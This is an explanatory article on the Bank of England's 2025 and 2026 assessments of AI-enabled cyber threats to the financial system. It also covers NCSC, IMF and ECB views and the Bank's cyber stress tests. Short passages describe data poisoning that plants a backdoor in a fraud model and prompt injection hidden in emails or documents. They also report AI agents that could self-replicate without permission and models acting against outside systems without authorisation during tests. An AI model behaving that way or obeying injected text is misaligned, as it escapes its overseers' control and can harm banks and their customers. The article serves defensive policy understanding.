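# The Bank of England's 2025 report on AI and the cyber threat to finance

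## What is the Financial Policy Committee, and why does it care about cyberattacks?

The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) of the Bank of England, Britain's central bank, published *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* on 9 April 2025. The FPC looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. The report explained where the committee thought artificial intelligence could threaten financial stability and how it planned to monitor those risks. It announced no new rules.

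The committee named four areas of concern. Banks and insurers could come to rely on AI for core decisions such as whom to lend to, and a flaw in widely used models could then lead many of them to misprice risk at once. Traders using similar AI could take similar positions and all sell together in a crisis. Financial firms could depend on a handful of AI suppliers and be unable to replace one quickly if it failed. Finally, AI could make cyberattackers more capable, though it could help defenders too. Banks that use no AI would still face this threat, because attackers could use AI against them.

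The 2025 report defines AI broadly as "the simulation of human intelligence by machines". This covers established machine learning, some of which financial firms have used for a decade or more, as well as generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Bank uses the same definition in its regular survey of AI in finance, so a firm counted there as an AI user may be running a decision tree or a chatbot.

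### The single firm and the system

The FPC's main job is to find and reduce systemic risk, which is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide services such as payments and credit. Its secondary job is to support the government's economic policy, which helps explain why a paper about risks begins with several pages on productivity.

Other bodies supervise individual firms. The Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) checks that banks, insurers and the largest investment firms are safe and sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which is separate from the Bank, oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Their leadership overlaps with the FPC's. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the FPC's members include the deputy governor responsible for prudential regulation and the FCA's chief executive,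 while a Treasury official attends without a vote.

The second layer exists because the system could still be fragile even if a supervisor were satisfied with every firm it oversees. Each firm looks after itself, and often has neither the information nor the incentive to work out how its choices affect everyone else. The committee says firms can be "outcome agnostic" about the system as a whole.

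The 2025 report therefore relies on a distinction between microfinancial and macrofinancial vulnerabilities. Microfinancial vulnerabilities are weaknesses in one firm that determine how badly a shock hurts it, such as an out-of-date server or staff who cannot recognise a fraudulent email. Macrofinancial vulnerabilities are features of the financial system that make a shock worse when firms have such weaknesses. For example, if every large bank runs the same program, this does harm only if the program has an exploitable flaw, in which case every large bank has the flaw at the same time. Both uses of "vulnerability" are wider than the one in computer security, where the word means a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use.

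The committee explained what this means for breakdowns and attacks in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published on 27 March 2024. The paper covers operational resilience, the ability of firms and the system to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to their operations. The committee identified four system-level weaknesses: dense, hard-to-see connections between firms, reliance on a few providers, flaws that many firms share, and everyone's dependence on timely and accurate data.

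### How one attack could spread

If a cyberattack stops a large bank from sending payments, the firms waiting for its money are affected first. Banks do not set aside cash for every payment they will make in a day, because they count on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. Other banks can therefore run short of cash even though nobody has attacked them.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), a Bank staff paper that expands on the committee's March 2024 approach, describes an attack on an American technology supplier that made it harder for several banks to send payments over Fedwire, a US payment system. Two researchers, Kotidis and Schreft, used confidential data to trace the effects. Other banks received fewer payments than they expected, and to keep the shortage from spreading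 they had to draw on their reserves or borrow from the central bank or one another. In a wider attack, more banks would turn to those same sources at once.

A firm that suspects an infection at a counterparty will want to cut the connection. This is right from the firm's own point of view, but it can make matters worse. In November 2023, ransomware (malicious software that locks up systems or data until the victim pays) struck ICBC Financial Services, an American broker-dealer that clears trades in US government bonds. ICBC disconnected from the bank BNY Mellon. The infection went no further, but as Adeney and colleagues recount, the disconnection also left ICBC without access to the electronic platform on which those bonds settle. Its clients had to send their trades by other routes, and a backlog built up, but the damage stayed small, largely because those routes existed.

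An attack on a supplier that several banks use can disrupt all of them at once. In January 2023, a ransomware attack on ION, which provides clearing services for derivatives in a market with few alternatives, disrupted the processing of trades. A year later, a ransomware attack on EquiLend, a securities trading platform, made it harder for its clients to meet their reporting duties and manage their risks. As a result, regulators had less information about who had lent securities to whom. Even good contingency plans can fail if several firms rely on the same backup, because it may not have enough capacity for all of them.

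Loss of confidence comes last and is the hardest to repair. A bank can process payments by hand for a while, or find money elsewhere, but it has no such workaround for lost trust. The Financial Policy Committee therefore judged in March 2024 that a loss of confidence was the most likely way for an operational disruption to lead to financial instability. Cyberattacks can damage confidence more than ordinary outages because for hours or days nobody may know who is responsible, whether the attack is over, or whether the records are still correct. Customers of a healthy bank may withdraw their money because they think it runs the same software as the bank that was attacked, and lenders may hold back for the same reason. The resulting run can cause the healthy bank to fail even though it was never attacked.

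No operational incident in the UK had been that serious when the committee wrote this. In the 2025 report, it observed that recent ransomware attacks on financial firms and their suppliers had not affected financial stability, but had shown how disruption at one firm can cause disruption at others. It did not name the firms there, but a nearly identical sentence in the 2024 paper lists ION, ICBC and EquiLend.

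The other case in the 2025 report was an accident, which the committee raised when discussing AI suppliers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed software update that disrupted around 8.5 million Windows devices worldwide, including some at British high street banks. Adeney and colleagues found no evidence of malicious intent, and no risk to financial stability because the problem was resolved quickly.

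These episodes offer some reassurance, but less than their number suggests. The three ransomware attacks were hostile, but each struck one firm, and the rest of the market could work around it. CrowdStrike's update hit many organisations at once, but the company was trying to fix the problem quickly. An attacker can choose the worst moment and has no reason to help repair the damage. The SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which intruders exploited a weakness in widely used software, came closer to being both hostile and widespread, though the intruders were mainly interested in spying. The committee worries about a deliberate attempt to disrupt many financial firms at once, and none of these incidents tested how the system would cope with that.

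### A deadline for payments

British policy requires financial firms to prepare for cyberattacks that succeed. Under rules that came into force on 31 March 2022, firms must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each one, meaning the most disruption to the service that they can accept before it causes serious harm. Boards must approve these choices, and firms must show by testing that they could stay within each limit in a "severe but plausible" disruption. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to demonstrate all this, nine days before the FPC published the 2025 report.

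Firms left to themselves would tend to set these limits with their own customers in mind. In its March 2024 approach, the committee added expectations for firms whose failure could hurt everyone: the systemically important banks, the largest insurers, and market infrastructures such as payment systems and clearing houses. When these firms decide which services are important, the committee expects them to consider three that the whole economy needs: payments and settlement, channelling savings into lending and investment, and insurance against risk. It also expects them to consider how their own emergency measures would affect others, a concern the ICBC disconnection illustrated.

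The committee set its own impact tolerance for critical payments. It expects the financial system to be able to complete them by the end of the value date, which the Bank of England defines as the day on which a payment is due, even in severe but plausible scenarios. A system that fails in the afternoon therefore has much less time to recover than one that fails at eight in the morning.

Two recent outages stopped settlement for hours, but Adeney and colleagues report that all payments settled by the end of the day both times, within the committee's tolerance. On 14 August 2023 a technical fault stopped settlement for six hours in the Bank's core system, which settles over £700 billion on an average day, and in CHAPS, the British system for high-value payments. Settlement resumed at lunchtime and the backlog was gone by mid-afternoon. On 18 July 2024 CHAPS settlement stopped for four hours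 because a service from Swift, the international messaging network, failed. Because both outages were caused by faults rather than attacks, people could trust the data in the systems once they came back.

In 2022 the Bank of England ran a cyber stress test, in which firms worked through a hypothetical attack that corrupted data in retail payments. Afterwards the Financial Policy Committee kept its tolerance, which calls for recovery by the end of the value date, but accepted that there could be incidents in which trying to meet that deadline would do more harm to financial stability than missing it. A bank that makes payments based on false balances spreads the errors to everyone it pays. It may do better to wait, and to help customers in the meantime with emergency cash or larger overdrafts.

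That exception is sensible but awkward, because the deadline is least strict when an intruder has quietly altered records, which is among the more damaging things a skilled intruder could do. The tolerance also covers only payments. In March 2024 the committee was still considering whether to set one for any other vital service.

### How the industry ranks the threat

Twice a year the Bank asks people who manage risk in financial firms which five risks would have the greatest impact on the UK financial system if they came about. The Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents named cyberattack in the first half of 2026, and 26% put it first. Only geopolitical risk ranked higher, at 95% and 46%. The FPC has long held that international tension makes cyberattacks more likely.

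Some 77% of respondents also placed cyberattack among the risks that would be most challenging for their own firm to manage, the highest share the survey has recorded. Yet 93% were very or fairly confident in the stability of the financial system over the next three years. These answers are compatible because someone can think an attack would be terrible and still expect the system to cope.

The survey measures the opinions of only 57 firms, and the Bank of England gives every response equal weight, whether it comes from a large bank or a hedge fund. The share of respondents naming cyberattacks has moved between 70% and 85% since the second half of 2022, with no clear trend. The share naming risks from AI jumped from 7% in the second half of 2023 to 32%, but the AI concerns the Bank singled out were high share prices for AI companies and the loss of jobs. It is unclear from the figures how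 many respondents already had AI-enabled attacks in mind, because the Bank files each answer under a single heading, and such an attack could go under either cyberattacks or AI.

Firms answered between 19 January and 16 February 2026. That July, the committee pointed out in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that firms had answered before developers announced the latest frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the time. The 82% therefore reflects how worried the industry was about cyberattacks before it knew what those models could do.

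## How did the 2025 report say AI would change attack and defence?

The Financial Policy Committee thought that criminals could use AI against financial firms or attack the AI that firms run, and that AI-made disinformation could hurt the wider economy. It did not predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It covered AI and cyberattacks in fewer than a thousand words, under the heading "Changing external cyber threat environment", and nearly every claim there is about what "could" happen, without dates or probabilities. The only real attacks it mentioned were recent ransomware incidents, which it did not connect with AI.

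### Criminals with better tools

The Bank of England's committee wrote that AI could let attackers work with "greater sophistication and scale than was previously possible". This means that a gang could attempt attacks it used to lack the skill for, and use its existing methods on many more targets, for instance by writing a different email to each of a bank's ten thousand employees.

Fraud was the committee's most concrete example. Generative AI can produce deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) and text tailored to a single reader, both of which could help criminals manipulate a firm's staff or customers.

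The engineering firm Arup lost about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to a deepfake in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting them to a video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first, but put the doubts aside and made 15 transfers. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, police believed that the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips and recordings of the chief financial officer. The recording could not answer questions, and the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

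Police were still investigating that June. Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* reported that the fraud cost Arup £25 million in its 2024 accounts, and that the firm described the matter as resolved a year later. Arup wrote in its annual report that the attack had not affected its networks or its financial stability. That is easy to believe, because an employee with the authority to make payments made them, so nobody had to break into anything. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said that people with very little technical skill can copy a voice, image or even video with freely available tools.

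A large bank could absorb a loss of that size. The danger to the financial system would be greater if criminals used the same deception to obtain, for example, an administrator's password to a payment system.

Financial firms may already be among the victims of a larger fraud. In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three men over a $129 million scheme, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the men targeted thousands of companies and used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. The alleged victims include a Rhode Island bank, a British financial technology company and a Massachusetts mutual fund company, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. Extradition requests are pending, and no court has tried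 the case.

The committee also warned that money launderers and terrorist financiers could use AI to get around firms' controls. It gave no example, but in August 2023 Hong Kong police had arrested nine people over a ring suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans. The case involved only HK$200,000, but the ring targeted identity checks, which banks also need to combat money laundering.

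### Attacks on a firm's own AI

A bank that adopts AI also gives attackers something new to attack. They might corrupt the data a model learns from, a method called data poisoning. Suppose a bank trains a fraud-detection model on past payments that its staff have labelled honest or fraudulent. An attacker who slips in enough false examples could teach the model to approve any payment with a certain unusual feature. The model might still do well in ordinary tests, because few test payments would have that feature. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises G7 finance ministers and central bank governors, warned that attackers could plant such hidden weaknesses and exploit them later.

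In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction. This can work because the model receives its owner's instructions and other people's words as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker needs no access to the training data. The committee was thinking of chatbots and other models open to customers or the public, which attackers might manipulate into revealing confidential information.

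An attacker can also hide the instruction in a document or email that the model will read later, without interacting with the model directly. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that attackers could already use such techniques to get from an AI system into the wider systems connected to it. The harm depends on what the model can access. An assistant that reads staff email and makes payments could do much more damage than a chatbot that has only a bank's opening hours.

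The committee was also concerned about flaws in outside suppliers' software or hardware, which a bank may be unable to inspect. It added that attackers might one day combine AI with quantum computing, but left that for later monitoring.

### One flaw, many banks

When many important firms use the same model, they share its flaws, and these attacks become a matter for the committee rather than for each bank's supervisor. An attacker who breaks into one bank must normally learn the next bank's systems almost from scratch, but a way to manipulate a shared model may work at every bank that uses it. The committee thought a large attack of this kind could then spread to other firms through operational links or a general loss of confidence.

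In 2025 this was mostly a worry about the future. The best figures come from the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms. When firms named their main outside suppliers of AI models, the top three accounted for 44% of all the names given, up from 18% in 2022. These percentages count mentions and do not show how many firms use the same model. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, made up 17% of all AI uses. Firms rated only 12% of those uses as highly important, so highly important uses of foundation models were about 2% of all AI uses.

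This reassurance is limited because the rating measures how much a business depends on a tool, while an intruder cares more about what the tool gives access to. Firms may also not know what they share. About 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and firms expected "hidden" models, embedded in other products, to be among the fastest-growing risks.

The committee's only example of disinformation was that deepfakes could worsen existing geopolitical tensions, which would make the economy more uncertain and so indirectly hurt financial firms. It did not discuss a faked video about a particular bank. That seems an odd omission, since the committee named a general loss of confidence as one way a cyberattack could spread, and a convincing fake could frighten depositors without any break-in.

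### What the committee left out

The committee did not use the word "phishing" (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software) in the passage, although its remark about personalised text covers much of the same threat. More importantly, it wrote about weaknesses in firms' AI but never discussed attackers using AI to search ordinary software for flaws. "Greater sophistication" could include such searches, but few readers would guess that.

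A footnote cites the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, for the general threat. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It expected AI to help attackers most with phishing and other deception, because generative AI removes the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal that an email is fake. The least skilled criminals would benefit most from this, though they started from a low base.

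The NCSC was much less worried about AI's effect on the search for vulnerabilities. It thought AI would make the search more efficient but that it would still rely on human experts, so any limited gain would go to attackers who were already capable. This forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and the NCSC said it should keep that assumption under review.

The committee therefore had some reason to write about deception and leave out finding flaws. But the forecast was more than a year old by April 2025, and it included a warning that the committee did not repeat. After a software company releases a patch for a flaw, attackers can still exploit that flaw on any machine whose owner has not installed the patch. The NCSC wrote that attackers were already exploiting flaws sooner after each patch was released, and that AI would probably worsen the problem by finding unpatched machines faster.

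Four weeks after the 2025 report came out, the NCSC changed its emphasis. It now thought the most significant development was highly likely to be AI that helps people find and exploit vulnerabilities. The time between a flaw being disclosed and being exploited had shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly reduce it further. Skilled attackers would also get better at finding flaws that nobody had patched or perhaps even noticed. If defences did not keep up, there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

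The NCSC still considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved. In 2026, AI models began to find flaws in large numbers, which confirmed the NCSC's view that finding them was important.

### How AI could help defenders

The committee discussed the benefits for defence only briefly, saying that AI could help firms identify malicious software automatically and spot illicit finance. It also said that firms expected the benefits of AI for cybersecurity and for fighting money laundering to grow significantly over three years.

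In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, 37% of firms already used AI for cybersecurity, and 62% either used it or planned to within three years. For fraud detection, the figures were 33% and 64%. Firms rated cybersecurity among the areas where AI already helped most, but they also ranked cybersecurity as the greatest systemic risk from AI. These ratings are opinions on a five-point scale, and the survey did not measure how many attacks the tools had stopped.

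The G7 Cyber Expert Group offered a fuller list in September 2025. It thought AI could:

- notice unusual activity on a network and respond at machine speed
- detect new patterns of payment fraud, deepfakes that criminals use to pass identity checks, and AI-written phishing emails
- predict system failures, find software vulnerabilities and decide which to patch first
- summarise incidents for security staff and recommend responses
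- monitor suppliers for signs of risk

The third item on the list matters most here, because a bank or software company that finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone exploits it. The group also named phishing and automated exploit development among the threats, both of which were missing from the Bank's passage five months earlier. It set no rules or expectations for firms, but it warned that institutions without AI expertise could be disproportionately vulnerable.

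### Does the conclusion follow?

The committee concluded that AI's effect is "bi-directional", that firms and attackers might enter a technological arms race, and that the overall effect on financial stability is uncertain. This follows, but it is general enough to apply to many other technologies. The overall effect depends on how much AI raises the risk and how much it lowers it, and the committee estimated neither.

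The NCSC went further in its January 2024 assessment. It expected AI-assisted defence to offset some of the threat, though it said nobody knew how much, and it still thought attacks would almost certainly become more numerous and more damaging. This does not contradict the 2025 report, because the financial system could cope with more attacks. But someone who read only that report might think the number of attacks was as likely to fall as to rise.

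Weighing total gains against total losses also leaves out how they are distributed. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not, because it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI defences by 2027. The average bank could become safer while a small supplier on which twenty banks rely falls behind, and the supplier may matter more for financial stability. Attackers can also use a new model on the day they get it, whereas a bank has to test a patch before installing it on a payment system, so defenders could be much worse off at first even if they eventually benefit more than attackers.

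While the balance between attack and defence is uncertain, supervisors can do little except try to reduce the uncertainty. The committee planned to follow AI-related cyber risk through supervisors' contacts with firms, the G7 group, and an AI taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which British firms and authorities plan for disruption together. None of these routinely produces a figure that would show whether attackers or defenders are gaining the advantage. A better guide would be how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws, compared with how quickly important firms and their suppliers patch them. If attackers speed up more than defenders do, the balance is shifting towards attackers, regardless of how many banks have bought AI security tools.

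Supervisors can also act before they know the net effect. A bank has to restore its payments by the end of the day whether a person or an AI model found the way in, so it makes sense to demand good recovery plans.

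## How did the committee's assessment change in 2026?

In the 2025 report, the FPC left open whether AI would make the financial system more or less safe from cyberattacks. In the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the committee wrote that progress in frontier AI since December meant "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability" from cyber and operational weaknesses.

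In the first quarter, the committee reviewed its four areas of concern and judged that the risks were likely to rise. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The 2025 report had not discussed AI that searches ordinary software for flaws, but such searches were the main subject of a chapter in July 2026.

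### Tests without defenders

Much of the committee's evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. Two years earlier, AISI had found that the best models could complete only short, self-contained hacking tasks. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out multi-stage attacks with little human help. One challenge was to work out how a program functions without its source code, which is called reverse engineering. GPT-5.5 finished it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needs about 12 hours.

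AISI had also built two harder "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into and move through step by step. No earlier model had completed either range, but the new models completed both. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network without human assistance. The ranges are better evidence than the timed puzzle because a real intrusion is long and a model has to recover from its mistakes.

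However, the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders. A real bank has staff and software that watch for intruders and can cut them off mid-attack. The committee therefore stressed that AISI had not shown that a model could reliably break into a well-defended target unnoticed. It also cited METR, an independent research organisation, which concluded in May that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission, but not robustly. That study did not test hacking directly, but the committee took it as a sign that the best models still struggled to work covertly for long.

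AISI also gave several reasons why its tests might have understated the models' peak abilities. The longest task in its main set of cyber tests takes a person 12 hours, so the set provides little evidence about how models perform on longer tasks. Adrian and colleagues noted that Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard hacking benchmark, which means that a better model could not score higher. Supervisors who rely on such scores will learn least about the most capable models.

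The committee warned firms not to assume that AI's current limits would last. METR measures progress by the length of programming task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a human. In March 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every seven months. By early 2026, its estimate was four months, and by July the best models had reached 16 hours.

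### Thousands of flaws

The rest of the evidence came from people using the new models to find flaws so that someone could fix them. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The company had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the maintainers of 281 projects.

A candidate is only a suspected flaw, and someone has to check it before reporting it. The other 21,000 may include real flaws, but not all of them would necessarily give an attacker a way into a bank. The figures suggest that finding a possible flaw has become far quicker than dealing with one.

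Software companies saw a similar surge. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, around 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually reports fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but its May update covered 26, and AI models had found most of the underlying problems. These counts include trivial bugs as well as dangerous ones, so they measure the workload better than the danger.

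Adrian and colleagues note that the flaws included a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg that had gone undetected in more than a million automated tests. They also point out that AI can search old or specialised code in languages that few human attackers know. This puts banks that still run such code at greater risk, since its obscurity used to give them some protection.

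### Who gains the advantage?

The committee thought that whether attackers or defenders gained more would depend on how much further the models improve, how soon attackers get hold of them, and how quickly firms speed up their repairs.

Better models help both attackers and banks, but perhaps not equally. An attacker needs only one flaw that everyone else has missed, while a bank has to deal with many more, including those in its suppliers' software. Finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it is also a narrower job than repairing it safely across a large organisation. If AI improves faster at the narrower job, attackers could gain an advantage even when banks use the same model.

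In July, attackers still had trouble using the best models. Developers kept the weights (the numbers that make up a model) secret, and either limited access to trusted users or added safeguards meant to block harmful requests. Long hacking attempts were also expensive to run. These barriers gave defenders a head start, but the committee did not expect it to last. Criminals can get around the safeguards, take over a legitimate user's account or steal the weights, and models have become steadily cheaper to run.

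They can also wait for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run and alter it. AISI estimated that open-weight models might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and found that their safeguards were often easy to remove. If the lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early August and early December 2026. This is a rough guide, because a model can lag by different amounts in different skills. The committee added that open-weight models are cheaper to run, so they could become dangerous before they fully catch up. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI's cyber abilities were developing over months, not years.

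The third factor is the only one that banks control. When a bank hears of a flaw, it must check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, work out which systems contain it, and give it to the right team. The team must then fix it, test the fix and install it on a system that customers may be using at that moment. Each manual step gives an attacker more time. Old technology and slow approval procedures lengthen the delay, and a bank may have to wait for a supplier to write the patch. Smaller firms often have simpler systems, but fewer specialists and less money for faster repairs.

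### Three scenarios

The committee did not say which side would win. It sketched three scenarios and attached no probabilities to them.

In the best case, defenders stay ahead. This requires that AI does not rapidly become better at attacking, that its abilities do not spread quickly to criminals, and that firms adapt in time. The number of unfixed flaws then stays roughly stable. Even so, banks have to patch constantly and divert money from other investments, and they may come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their defence. Attacks on other industries could still hurt banks if the victims fell behind on their loans, but the committee assumed that this effect would be small.

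In the middle scenario, the largest firms defend themselves well but the suppliers they share do not. Models improve, though not enough to break reliably into well-defended targets, so the danger comes through a small software supplier, a common piece of code, or a telecoms or energy company. Suppose twenty banks use the same small company to verify customers' identities. If an intruder gets in, all twenty lose the service. Even if the intruder fails, the supplier may shut everything down as a precaution.

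In the worst scenario, AI becomes much better at cyberattacks, criminals get it quickly, and firms adapt too slowly. Known but unfixed flaws pile up, including in software used across the industry. Attackers could exploit the same flaw at several banks at once, or banks could rush to install patches without testing them properly. Suppliers might be unable to help all their customers at the same time. Payments, trading and settlement could then be disrupted together, and confidence could fall.

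The committee expected much more patching in all three scenarios, and therefore more mistakes and a greater risk of disruption.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bank learns of 500 flaws a month and fixes 300. Its backlog grows by 200 a month, reaching 2,400 after a year. Suppose also that each fix needs its own patch and that 1% of patches cause an outage, so the bank has three outages a month. If it triples its patching to 900 a month, it clears the backlog in six months but has nine outages a month during that time. After that, it still needs 500 patches a month to keep up, which cause five outages a month, two more than it had at the start, even if nobody attacks it.

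| Invented example | Patches a month | Change in backlog a month | Outages a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling behind | 300 | +200 | 3 |
| Catching up | 900 | −400 | 9 |
| Keeping pace | 500 | 0 | 5 |

In practice, one update often fixes many flaws, and a sensible bank fixes its payment system before less important ones. Better automated testing would lower the failure rate, but if rushing doubled it to 2%, the bank would have 18 outages a month while catching up. The committee told firms to plan for a lasting increase in patching.

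### What changed by the end of the year

The FPC sounded more worried in November. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November, it wrote that frontier AI had continued to advance since July, singling out AI agents and open-weight models, and that these developments were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". In July it had called open-weight models a medium-term issue. Two conditions for the best scenario, slow progress in attack and slow spread to criminals, therefore looked less likely than in July.

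The committee also mentioned recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, models had carried out unauthorised activities against other organisations' systems. The 2025 report's passage on cyberattacks was about people misusing AI and did not consider that a model might attack an outside system without being asked to.

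According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the following two years. This figure measures expectations rather than actual attacks, and "moderate" is a broad category. Still, it covers the latest models, which the Bank's earlier survey of systemic risks came too soon to include.

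On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. He pointed out that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But Martin noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in the number of flaws attackers exploited.

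Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) described criminals using software designed for authorised security tests, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC stressed that they exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

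These findings support only part of the committee's July argument. AI tools had spread to criminals within months, but the criminals were getting in through familiar weaknesses, and the many newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a comparable rise in attacks. That should encourage banks that keep up with basic security. It is less reassuring for banks with many overdue repairs, because attackers can now try many more targets for the same money.

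The models also kept improving. On 1 December, five days after the committee's report, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had solved the hardest range AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had not planted a flaw in it for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to patch within hours.

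### The view from the ECB and the IMF

The European Central Bank (ECB) was more willing to say that attackers might win. On 16 November it published Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026) as part of its own review of financial stability. The study argues partly that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster while defence becomes more expensive. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) reported that the ECB saw risks even for banks with strong security, because they depend on outside providers and have unequal access to advanced models.

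The restrictions on the best models, which the FPC thought would give defenders more time, help only the defenders who have access to those models. A bank without access may face attackers with better tools than its own, and other banks may be connected to it. Adrian and colleagues raised a similar concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners use AI to find and fix software flaws. They thought the benefits might remain concentrated in a few countries and institutions, while banks in poorer countries, which depend on much of the same software, could be slow to install the patches.

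In the IMF note, Adrian and colleagues likewise wrote that AI could tilt the balance in attackers' favour and that AI-enabled defences might not fully make up for it. Like the NCSC, they were less concerned about new kinds of attack than about the speed and scale of attacks, especially where many banks share a flawed component.

They cited the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that activity by attackers using AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. Intruders needed an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the network. For several years, attackers had also been exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure, and more often on or before the day of disclosure. AI cannot fully explain this trend, because it began long before Mythos Preview.

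The IMF note's main addition to the committee's analysis is its greater emphasis on limiting the damage once an intruder is inside, for example by dividing a network into sealed-off parts. The FPC concentrated on how quickly firms could find and fix flaws, although it also asked them to control access and prepare for recovery. Adrian and colleagues noted that the vast majority of the attacks CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software and moved through authorised routes. Patching does little to stop an intruder who has a stolen password, but a divided network might keep that intruder away from the payment system.

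### Encryption

In 2025 the committee briefly mentioned that attackers might one day combine AI with quantum computing. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects payments and customer data. By July 2026, the committee was telling firms to start planning their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand such a machine. It wanted them to map where they used encryption and to be able to speed up the move if necessary. At an industry roundtable in late November, the Bank urged firms to act now, according to Clancy's *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (2026).

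The committee's reason in July was mainly that AI's rapid progress showed that quantum computing could also advance faster than expected, and less that attackers might combine the two technologies. Replacing encryption will be much harder than installing an ordinary patch, because a bank has to find every place it uses the old methods, and its suppliers and the firms it exchanges data with have to change too.

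## How do the Bank's stress tests and rules prepare firms for AI-enabled attacks?

The Bank of England began rehearsing cyberattacks with financial firms well before AI models could carry them out. Its main exercise was the cyber stress test, now called the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST).

The Bank's cyber stress test differs from its better-known capital tests. In a capital test, the Bank imagines a severe recession and calculates whether each large bank would have enough capital left after its losses. Banks have to take part, and supervisors will probably make any bank that falls short strengthen its finances. In July 2026 the Bank cited past capital tests as evidence that British banks could absorb a severe energy shock and keep lending, but a bank with plenty of capital may still be unable to send a payment.

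The Bank of England's cyber stress tests have no pass mark. According to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the tests are exploratory, and the Bank invites all systemically important firms to take part voluntarily, in rotation. Firms may be more open about their weaknesses if they aren't graded, but a firm that knows it is badly prepared can also decline.

The Bank gives participating firms a scenario, and they work out which of their services would stop, who would be harmed and how they would respond. In 2024 they supplied data and then discussed their responses in workshops. Comparing the responses matters because plans that look sensible separately can conflict. For example, one bank might plan to borrow from a second, while the second plans to stop dealing with any bank that may be infected. The first bank's plan would then fail, and neither bank would have discovered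 this alone.

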